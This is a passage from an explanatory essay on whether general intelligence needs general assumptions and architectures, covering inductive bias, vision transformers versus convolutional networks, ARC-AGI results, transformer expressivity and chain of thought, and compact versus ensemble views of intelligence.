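| It is a simple conjunction | $3^{20}$, or 3.5 billion | 532 |
| It is a conjunction of at most two conditions | 801 | 226 |

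A simple conjunction is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "has a job and has no unpaid debts". For each of the 20 answers, a rule can require yes, require no, or accept either, so there are $3^{20}$ possible rules.

Without any assumption, the formula gives a number of examples larger than the number of possible applicants. The program can then only memorise, as with the lamp whose wiring could be anything. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts Tom Mitchell's 1980 proof that a learner without biases cannot do better than this. The formula's number is always enough, but it may be more than necessary. If every applicant were equally likely, a program that memorised decisions and tossed a coin for unfamiliar applicants would reach an error rate of 5% after about 2.4 million examples.

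Most of the reduction in examples comes from the weakest assumption in the table. The number of examples depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so excluding half of them saves only 14 examples. To learn from hundreds of examples instead of millions, the program has to exclude almost all of the candidates, but almost all of them are patternless anyway.

The 1,000-bit assumption is much less useful in practice, because the program would have to search through about $2^{1{,}001}$ candidates. If the program assumes the rule is a conjunction, it can instead list all 40 possible conditions, a yes and a no for each question, and cross out every condition that some approved applicant fails. The remaining conditions form its rule. This stronger assumption cuts the data needed by a factor of 26 and makes an infeasible search easy.

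### What if the assumption is false?

The guarantee holds only if the bank's rule is among the candidates. Suppose the bank lends to people who have a job or a pension, but not both. No conjunction can express this rule. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, no conjunction does better than "has a job and has no pension", which is wrong about a quarter of applicants however many examples the program sees.

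The shortcut does even worse. Some of the approved applicants have only a job and others have only a pension, so the program crosses out every condition about jobs and pensions. With enough examples it crosses out all the other conditions too, so it approves everyone and is wrong half the time.

The program could at least detect this failure, because its sample contains people whom the bank turned down but its own rule would approve. A *soft* assumption lets it recover without help. The program can split its prior probability as the extended specialist predictor did, giving half to the conjunctions in equal shares and half to programs of every kind. It then picks the most probable rule that fits the sample. The earlier argument still works with $\ln(1/P(h))$ in place of $\ln|H|$, where $P(h)$ is the prior probability of the bank's rule.

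If the rule is a conjunction, the program now needs 546 examples instead of 532, a small increase for protection against a false assumption. If the rule is the one about jobs and pensions, and takes 100 bits to write down, about 1,500 examples are enough, but searching for a 100-bit program would still take far too long.

### Fixed, soft and learned assumptions

A convolutional network has fixed assumptions about images. If a network layer turns one image of 100 by 100 pixels into another of the same size, and every input pixel connects to every output pixel, the layer has 100 million weights. If each output pixel depends only on the three-by-three square of pixels around it, the layer has about 90,000. A convolutional layer also uses the same weights at every position, which leaves nine. Its designers have assumed that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing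 wherever it appears. Training can't remove these assumptions, because the layer has no connections between distant pixels and no separate weights for different positions.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft assumptions are usually better. For example, when fitting a curve to data points, a quadratic is too rigid for complicated data, while a formula with powers up to $x^{15}$ can wiggle wildly between the points. Wilson keeps all 15 powers but adds a penalty that grows with the power, so that training uses the high powers only if the data require them. On three problems of varying complexity, with small and large samples, this did at least as well as both the quadratic and the unpenalized formula.

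Wilson reports similar results for neural networks. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties. A network with a soft preference for treating rotated molecules alike did about as well as one whose architecture guaranteed it. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the soft version did much better.

He also argues, against a common belief, that a more flexible model need not have weaker biases. Larger networks can represent more functions, yet after training they often compress to a smaller size than small networks do. He explains that as a network grows, the weight settings that fit the data in a simple way come to vastly outnumber those that fit it in a complicated way. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way, so their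 bias towards simple solutions could not have come from gradient descent.

A learner can also acquire assumptions from earlier training. If a program has already worked out the rules of 50 banks and all of them were short conjunctions about income and debt, it has good reason to try such rules first at the next bank. The program needed the earlier examples to learn this, but it can reuse what it learned. Similarly, a child can learn what "fork" means from one or a few forks, partly by assuming that things with the same name have the same shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman, 2018) notes that networks trained to recognise objects also develop this preference for shape, although nobody built it in.

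### Convolutional networks and transformers

Around 2020, computer vision researchers faced the practical question of whether to build assumptions into an architecture or let it learn them. Convolutional networks dominated the field. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tried the transformer, an architecture designed for text, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut each image into square patches and fed these to the network as if they were words in a sentence. The network started training with no information about which patches were next to each other and had to learn this from the images.

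A vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The order reversed when the initial training used 303 million images. After final training on ImageNet, a vision transformer recognised 87.76% of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network that had learned from the same 303 million. The transformer's initial training also took about a fifteenth of the computing time. A larger transformer reached 88.55%.

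The paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". This is true of the biases that engineers had built into convolutional networks. With enough images, the transformer learned much of what those biases provided. But the transformer had biases too, including the preference for simple solutions that Goldblum and colleagues studied.

Later work supports this interpretation. Wilson cites a 2023 study which found that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently than convolutional networks when an object moves across the image. Convolution is supposed to guarantee this consistency, but convolutional networks usually shrink the image between layers by skipping positions, so moving an object by one pixel can change which details survive. The transformers learned from data the same assumption that is built into convolutional networks.

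### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described the general pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers became faster, methods that relied on large amounts of search or learning outperformed those programs.

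The lesson is about which methods work best as data and computing power grow. The vision transformer did worse than convolutional networks when it was trained on only 1.3 million images. A hospital with records of 300 patients who have a rare disease can't collect much more data, so it still has good reason to use what doctors already know.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but still argue for specialisation. They distinguish using knowledge about a domain from concentrating on that domain. As computing power grows, they expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold. They think such a system will still do better if it works only on proteins, because it doesn't have to use capacity for anything else.

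The distinction is sound, because someone can choose a narrow target without knowing anything about how to reach it. But the bitter lesson doesn't support the claim that a narrow target is useful, so that claim needs its own evidence. Their main example, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, doesn't separate the benefit of a narrow target from the benefit of knowing how to reach it, since by their own account its success also depended on architectural choices made for that task. There is also recent evidence on the other side. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that, on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, its general model Claude Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). That is a single benchmark, and some of the specialists still beat the model.

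### World models as assumptions

Goldfeder and colleagues also say that a system that adapts quickly needs "strong assumptions about the world". The loan example supports this, because a learner with few examples must already have ruled out most possibilities. This isn't an argument against generality, because some strong assumptions are useful for more than one task.

Goldfeder and colleagues look for assumptions that serve many tasks, and expect to find them in world models, which predict the results of actions. Beth's map of the town is a simple world model. When her destination changes, she doesn't need to learn anything new, because she can try out routes on the map before she leaves. A robot that could predict how objects move when it pushes them could plan how to clear a table or pack a box without practising either task. Its model would make very strong assumptions, since it would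 rule out almost everything that might conceivably happen after a push, but those assumptions would apply to every task that involves pushing things.

They also prefer systems that learn a compact description of a scene and make predictions about that, rather than about every pixel. A camera pointed at a road records every leaf that moves in the wind, and no model can predict all those pixels. For driving, it is enough to predict things such as where the cars are and how fast they are moving. However, their definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence doesn't require any particular architecture.

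They doubt that language models, which predict text one small piece at a time, are suited to long tasks. They cite LeCun's argument that if each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong, all $n$ steps are right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The calculation assumes that one error ruins everything that follows, so it doesn't apply to a system that finds and corrects its mistakes, as people do in long tasks.

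### What people bring to a new game

People learn many video games within minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much of this speed comes from what players already assume. They changed the pictures in a simple game but kept the underlying game the same. In some versions, things such as ladders no longer looked like what they were. Other versions made objects hard to tell from the background, or gave different appearances to things that behaved alike.

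People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish some of the altered versions. Some very general assumptions were critical, such as that objects are what matters and that things which look alike will behave alike. These assumptions are strong in the sense of the loan example, because they rule out a huge number of possible games, but they hold in nearly every game and in most of everyday life. We can't learn from the experiment where they come from, because adults have had decades to learn them and many have played similar games before.

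Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence proposes a short list of such assumptions, drawn from *core knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology about what infants understand very early. Infants seem to expect objects to hold together and to keep existing when out of sight, and to expect some things, such as people and animals, to pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of number and geometry. Psychologists disagree about how much of this is innate. Chollet proposed that a test of intelligence should require no knowledge beyond this list, so that nobody could do well merely by having learned more facts.

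### ARC-AGI

The result was ARC-AGI, a series of tests now run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. A rule, such as "remove everything except the largest shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The system has to work out the rule, which changes from task to task, and apply it to a new grid.

A few pairs can be enough because each contains far more information than a yes-or-no decision about a loan. There are $10^{100}$ ways to colour a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours, so a single pair can eliminate almost every wrong rule. The hard part is thinking of the right rule, which isn't trivial for ordinary people either. A study cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* found that crowd-workers solved 64% of the first version's public evaluation tasks on average.

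The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must find out what the controls do and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result, with the score capped at 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. This penalises trying everything, so the score roughly measures how little experience a system needs.

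| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Models score higher when extra software preserves their reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with this software and 70.3% in the standard set-up. The software contains no information about the games, so the gain reflects memory rather than better assumptions.

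The older versions of ARC-AGI are nearly solved. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. In the foundation's yearly competition, where systems run offline, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

### Did the assumptions come from engineers or from training?

Some very small networks have also done surprisingly well. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights and improves its answer by passing it through the same network repeatedly. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that matched it on ARC-AGI-1 after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76%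 on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million weights that solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. By December another network of about this size, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

Engineers supplied some of the assumptions behind these results. Cognizant's network receives the position of each cell in two dimensions, so it doesn't have to discover that the data are grids. Its engineers also trained it on altered copies of the tasks. If such copies include rotated or recoloured grids, they teach a network that direction and colour often don't matter. The rest of the assumptions came from training on ARC tasks. Vakde says that every concept needed in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks, so a network can learn the concepts from one set and recombine them in the other. The sharp drop on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that these assumptions fit the first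 version of ARC much better than the second.

Strategies that people write for a particular game transfer even less well. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with the help of handcrafted software, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The large models depend mainly on learned assumptions, which can mislead them too. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Both models repeatedly treated new games as versions of old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. In another game, Opus 4.7 learned two facts without forming a world model. It soon found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it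 had to turn the container before pouring.

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra did form a world model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Goldfeder and colleagues were right to expect world models to help with fast adaptation, but this one came from the kind of model they doubted, and engineers didn't have to write the games' rules into it. Astra presumably started each game with a much broader assumption, that a few simple rules would explain what it saw.

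The breadth of these learned assumptions is harder to determine. Opus 5 was the first of the high scorers, and Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement and could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, its output described the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers these results consistent with training on a particular genre of games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

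## Must the architecture be able to run any computation?

The extra software that raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 gave the system more memory, which is part of its architecture. A learner's assumptions influence which solution it finds, but its architecture limits which solutions it can run. Some researchers have argued that general intelligence needs a Turing-general architecture, meaning one that can run any computation.

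### Two arguments for a universal machine

The older argument comes from Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They proposed that intelligence requires a *physical symbol system*. Such a system stores symbols, which are physical patterns such as marks on paper or charges in a memory chip, and combines them into expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions.

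An expression *designates* a thing if it lets the system affect that thing or behave in a way that depends on it. If an expression designates a process, the system can *interpret* it by carrying out the process. In a kitchen robot, "kettle" designates the kettle if the robot can use the word to find the kettle, and the robot interprets "fill kettle" by filling it. The system must have room for an "essentially unbounded" number of expressions. A system that meets these requirements is a universal machine, because it can store a description of any process and run it.

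Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", meaning action with about the scope of human action. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, when analysed, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means only that someone could make a large enough symbol system intelligent by organising it in the right way, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding that organisation.

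They offered this as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, and said it could be false. Their evidence was that AI programs were handling more and more kinds of task, psychologists were successfully modelling human problem solving as the manipulation of symbols, and nobody had a rival theory specific enough to test. The last point is now much weaker, because neural networks are a very specific rival whose internal states nobody designs to be symbols. They don't refute the hypothesis, though, because researchers may yet find something like symbols inside them.

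Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, reaches the same requirement by a different argument. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a planning algorithm that can work with any world model the system builds. This requires Turing-generality because nobody knows in advance what a new subject will be like. The rules that describe markets look nothing like those that describe atoms, so a mind that has to deal with any new subject must be able to represent any structure.

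On Ruthenis's account, the planner also has to use the represented structure without practising first. For example, someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and gets an hour alone with the rules could work out that the centre is a good square before playing a single game, even mentally. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and the middle of each side on two.

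The argument shows that a capable mind must represent a huge variety of structures, including some that nobody has thought of yet, but not that it must be able to represent all of them. Ruthenis also infers that general intelligence is all or nothing because Turing-completeness is. This doesn't follow either, because something that comes in degrees can have an all-or-nothing prerequisite. Fitness comes in degrees, for example, even though a person must be alive to be fit.

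### Finite machines and trivial ones

One objection to the requirement is that no physical machine meets it, because running every possible computation takes unlimited memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so it has a huge but finite number of possible states. Strictly speaking, it is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as it reads its input. If general intelligence required unlimited memory, neither people nor computers could have it.

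The requirement makes more sense as a condition on what a machine could do with extra memory. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers by hand takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some paper. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 multiplications and more paper. Someone who relied on a table of answers would need about $10^{20}$ entries for the 10-digit numbers and a new table with about $10^{40}$ entries for the 20-digit ones. Both methods are finite, but only long multiplication can handle larger numbers with the same rules and more paper.

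On this reading, a Turing-general architecture is enormously useful in practice but not logically necessary. A large enough machine that wasn't Turing-general could still do every task anyone will ever set, provided the tasks had a maximum size.

Another possible objection is that the requirement is too easy to meet. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update together at each step. A cell that is off comes on if its right-hand neighbour is on. A cell that is on stays on unless both its neighbours are on. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that this system is Turing-general, so it can run any program if given the right starting pattern. If a program for general intelligence exists, Rule 110 can run it, yet nobody would say Rule 110 is close to being intelligent.

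Rule 110 is a counterexample only to the view that Turing-generality is sufficient for general intelligence. It also makes the claim that Turing-generality is necessary less interesting, because ordinary computers met this condition by about 1950, apart from their finite memory. Ruthenis could reply that those computers lacked the planning algorithm. But methods that search or plan with every possible program, from Levin search to AIXI, have existed on paper for decades, and they are too slow to be practical. A universal planner running on a universal machine would still lack the knowledge that makes planning fast.

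### Expressible, learnable and affordable

The claim that an architecture "can" perform a computation has three meanings that are easy to confuse. A computation is *expressible* if some setting of the network's weights would carry it out. It is *learnable* if training would find such a setting, given enough data and time. It is *practical to learn* if training would find one with an amount of data and computing power that someone could actually supply.

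One could argue that a transformer can learn bookkeeping, because bookkeeping is a computation and a transformer that writes out its reasoning can carry out any computation. It would follow that a company with enough old accounts can train one to do its books.

The premises establish only that some setting of the architecture's weights would do bookkeeping. To say that the architecture "can learn" bookkeeping is to assume also that gradient descent would find those weights. Hassabis makes the same assumption when he moves from Turing machines to what an architecture can learn. The company's plan also requires that its own accounts be enough training data. The plan might well succeed, but that would be because bookkeeping has a simple structure that training tends to pick up, and a different architecture might pick it up just as well.

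Gradient descent is powerful enough in principle to find complicated programs. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) constructs networks in which successive steps of gradient descent simulate the steps of a Turing machine. But the builder has to choose the Turing machine first, so the result gives no reason to expect ordinary training to discover an unknown program, let alone with little compute.

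### What a transformer can do in a single pass

A transformer reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and revises all the lists in parallel, layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token collect information from other tokens, with more weight on those that seem relevant. A network with 100 layers revises the lists 100 times, regardless of the text's length.

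Suppose that five balls of different colours lie under five cups, and the text lists a series of swaps: cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3, and so on. To find where the balls end up, a person would follow the swaps in order, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A machine that works in parallel can be quicker, because it can combine each neighbouring pair of swaps into one rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs until only one is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the network has a fixed number of layers.

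Some tasks have a shortcut. If every move shifted all the balls one place around a circle, the network could count the moves, which attention can do for many tokens at once. Counting doesn't work for swaps, because their order matters. Starting from red, green, blue, swapping the first two balls and then the last two gives green, blue, red. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives blue, red, green.

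Theorists study the limits of a single pass by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that one pass can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These problems can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

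Five balls can lie in 120 orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track them. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that, for circuits of this kind, tracking five objects is as hard as simulating any other finite automaton. Theorists call the class of problems at this level of difficulty $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and most believe it is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If they are right, no transformer can track arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass.

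### Has anyone proved the limit?

The belief that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller is unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. AI systems have since produced several major results in complexity theory, but none on this question.

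NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture in November. The conjecture is about circuits that add and multiply, and its proof leaves P versus NP open. In the same month, OpenAI published a paper that may also prove a new limit on general circuits. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers found in it an argument that any circuit that checks a list of $n$ items for duplicates needs at least about $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive constant $a$, but specialists have yet to confirm it. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to $n$. Separating $\mathsf{TC}^0$ from $\mathsf{NC}^1$ would require showing that, when the number of layers is fixed, some task needs more gates than any fixed power of $n$, such as $n^{100}$.

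Limits that depend on an unproved conjecture deserve some caution. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, although the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had publicly doubted it for years.

One limit, however, doesn't depend on a conjecture. Real networks store each number with a fixed number of bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite proofs that a single pass of such a network can do no more than a fixed-depth circuit without majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that those circuits can't tell whether an arbitrarily long list contains an odd number of 1s. A single pass therefore can't even track a ball under one of two cups through an arbitrarily long list of moves that either swap the cups or leave them alone, because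 the ball ends up in the other position only if the number of swaps is odd. The theorem applies as the list grows without limit, so a large network may still handle any list that people would give it.

### Writing out the steps

The task becomes much easier if the transformer can write down the order of the balls after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so it takes a small, fixed amount of work. For a thousand swaps, the model writes a thousand short lines. This text, often called a *chain of thought*, stores the intermediate results and lets the model take as many steps as the problem needs.

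Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing different amounts, and showed that it can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how such simulations work. Each token records what the machine wrote on its tape and which way the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. For example, if the head has moved right, right and left, it is one cell to the right of the start, so the transformer looks up what the machine wrote after the first move.

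A very short chain adds almost nothing to what a model can compute. If the input has 1,000 symbols and the chain uses a two-letter alphabet, there are only 1,024 possible chains of 10 letters. A circuit can check all of them at once and pick the one the model would have written. This check is infeasible for a chain of 1,000 letters, which has $2^{1{,}000}$ possibilities. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this idea to prove that a model stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if its chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

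| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | When $n$ is 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | About 10 | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| In proportion to $n$ | About 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can, and some harder problems |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | A million for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
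| No limit | No limit | Anything computable |

These results are about idealised networks. A 2021 proof by Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic that transformers are Turing-complete allowed numbers of arbitrary precision, so a single number could hold unlimited information. Merrill and Sabharwal need only enough bits of precision to count the tokens, about 20 for a million tokens and 40 for a trillion. But their simulation uses simplified attention, which is spread equally over the best-matching positions, and a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers in each layer. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with standard attention are Turing-complete at the same precision. Written steps also help when the precision is fixed. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which written steps let a network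 with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need many more.

The assumption about length is harder to satisfy. The transformer's text records every step the machine takes, and none of it can be erased. A program that rewrites one cell a million times needs only that cell on a Turing machine, but it needs a million tokens in this construction. Real models can read only a limited amount of text, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. At one step per token, such a model would run out of room after 256,000 steps, which a laptop could finish in about a quarter of a millisecond.

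A network can also take more steps without writing anything, by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, as the Tiny Recursive Model does. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a written chain can in the same number of rounds. They can do more than a written chain when the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In the cups example, each loop revises the information at every position, so about ten loops are enough to combine 1,000 swaps by repeatedly merging pairs, whereas ten written tokens add only ten symbols.

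### What training finds

These proofs all concern what an architecture can express. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested what networks learn through training. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The training examples had at most 40 symbols, and the tests had between 41 and 500. A network that had only learned patterns specific to short strings would fail on the longer ones.

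The title refers to Noam Chomsky's ranking of formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to process them. From bottom to top, the machines are finite automata, machines with a stack (a pile where only the top item is accessible), machines with a tape of limited length, and Turing machines.

The experiment included recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one symbol at a time and update a fixed set of numbers. It also included LSTMs, a kind of RNN that is better at counting. Some RNNs also had a stack or a tape. A design passed a task if its best network got at least 90% of the output symbols right. Guessing would get 50% on most tasks, including the one in the last column.

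| Design | Tasks passed, out of 15 | Score for writing a string twice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, single pass | 2 | 52.8% |
| RNN | 4 | 50.3% |
| LSTM | 5 | 57.6% |
| RNN with a stack | 7 | 52.8% |
| RNN with a tape | 11 | 100% |

Memory that the networks could read and write clearly helped, and they often used it in ways that suited the task. To reverse a string, for example, the stack network put each symbol on its stack and then took the symbols off in reverse order. Earlier proofs that even plain RNNs are Turing-complete relied on unlimited precision and time, but the RNNs that Delétang and colleagues trained behaved like finite automata.

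The failures had different causes. The network with a tape scored only 58.5% on binary multiplication, which takes more steps than the design allows. The transformer scored 62.3% on reversing strings, although it can express the solution in a single pass by copying the symbol at the opposite end into each output position. Delétang and colleagues suspect that it didn't learn to reverse longer strings because a transformer marks each token with its position, and training never included positions beyond 40. More data and larger networks didn't solve the problem.

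The transformers in the main experiment couldn't write intermediate steps, so their scores are weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens before answering. Delétang and colleagues also point out that a failed run doesn't rule out a setting of the weights that would work.

### Training on random programs

If broad training data make a learner more general, the extreme case is to train it on the output of every possible program. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) approximated this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a simple Turing-general language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict the symbols the programs printed. In theory, a network with unlimited capacity and data would learn to make the same predictions as a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method. But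 Grau-Moya and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a network could represent and learn those predictions.

The training used up to 64 million sequences of at most 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, but networks of all sizes predicted the output of longer programs less well. Transformers trained only on these data also did slightly better on the 15 tasks from the earlier study, so some of what they learned transferred. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers again failed to generalise, while LSTMs did better.

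Grau-Moya and colleagues' training data included every kind of pattern in principle, but most patterns almost never came up. If each of the seven instructions is equally likely, any particular program of 20 instructions turns up once in about $8 \times 10^{16}$ tries. They made interesting programs 137 times more common by changing the probabilities, and proved that a change of this kind need not exclude any program. Even so, a chess program or the works of Shakespeare would practically never appear, and most of the examples would be patterns that nobody needs. They note that language models have an advantage because people wrote the training text, so it fits the tasks people want done.

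### Adding tools and memory

A model that can't track the balls in a single pass can write a ten-line program to do it and run the program on an ordinary computer, which will follow a million swaps without a mistake. The network itself is no more general than before, but the network and the computer together are Turing-general, like a person with paper. Similarly, the head of a Turing machine is only a finite automaton, and the machine is general because the head can keep going back to the tape.

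If the computer counts as part of the system, then a thermostat connected to a laptop is also Turing-general by definition, which is further reason to treat the property as weak evidence of general intelligence. The thermostat can't make use of the laptop because it can't write a program. Access to a computer greatly extends what a language model can do, but only if the model identifies that the problem calls for a program, writes the right one and detects when the output is wrong.

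For some purposes, a model still needs tools after training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds* studied systems that call a model repeatedly, and tried to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to imitate one of them. None of the trained models matched the original system, and only the original improved with more calls.

Newell and Simon noted that early theorists tried to find out how small the control part of a universal machine could be. As far as they knew, nobody had tried putting most of a system's knowledge in the control. Today's language models come close to this because their weights act as the control and hold a vast amount of knowledge, while the text they write serves as a fairly small tape. Making such a system Turing-general takes little more than a loop and some extra storage, and nearly all of the work goes into training the weights.

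## Does a capable system run one general algorithm or many specific ones?

A trained network's weights could encode one procedure that works on every subject, or thousands that each work on one. We can't tell which from test scores alone, just as we couldn't use them to distinguish Alice's memorised routes from Beth's map. The best evidence comes from studying brains and the internals of trained networks.

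### Compact and ensemble intelligence

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, describes two possibilities. The *compact hypothesis* is that some algorithm efficiently solves most real-world problems without being a collection of narrower algorithms. The definition requires efficiency because random search would eventually solve any problem with finitely many possible answers. The *ensemble hypothesis* is that efficient general intelligence always consists of many narrow problem-solvers and machinery that chooses, creates and coordinates them.

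The hypotheses predict different amounts of transfer between domains. Suppose a system forecasts both football results and the weather, and its football forecasts improve. Its weather forecasts should improve too if one algorithm makes both kinds of forecast, but stay the same if separate algorithms make them.

A commenter on the essay objected that even a single algorithm needs knowledge that doesn't transfer. People get better at chess partly by learning about particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help them in Go. A lack of transfer is therefore only weak evidence against the compact hypothesis.

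The same commenter pointed out that "ensemble" covers two very different systems. One has a fixed set of specialists and can do little beyond what they already do. The other is "universally adaptable", meaning it creates a new specialist for each new kind of task. The commenter thought the best way to deal with a world as varied as ours may be "a general way of learning domain-specific optimizers".

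DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about adaptable systems, since there are too many possible problems for a fixed set of specialists to cover. DragonGod also refined the prediction about transfer, saying that improving the part that creates specialists helps a system learn new subjects faster but doesn't make it more accurate in subjects it has already learned.

An adaptable system fits the claim that general intelligence needs a general architecture and specific algorithms. Its architecture must be able to run whatever specialist algorithm it creates, and each specialist can exploit the particulars of its domain. But the part of the system that creates the specialists must also be general. When a laptop runs a route planner, the general part is the programmer, who could have written a chess program instead. An artificial general intelligence would have to do the programmer's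 job itself, so the claim holds only if "algorithms" means the learned algorithms and not the learning algorithm.

### Evolved modules or a universal learner?

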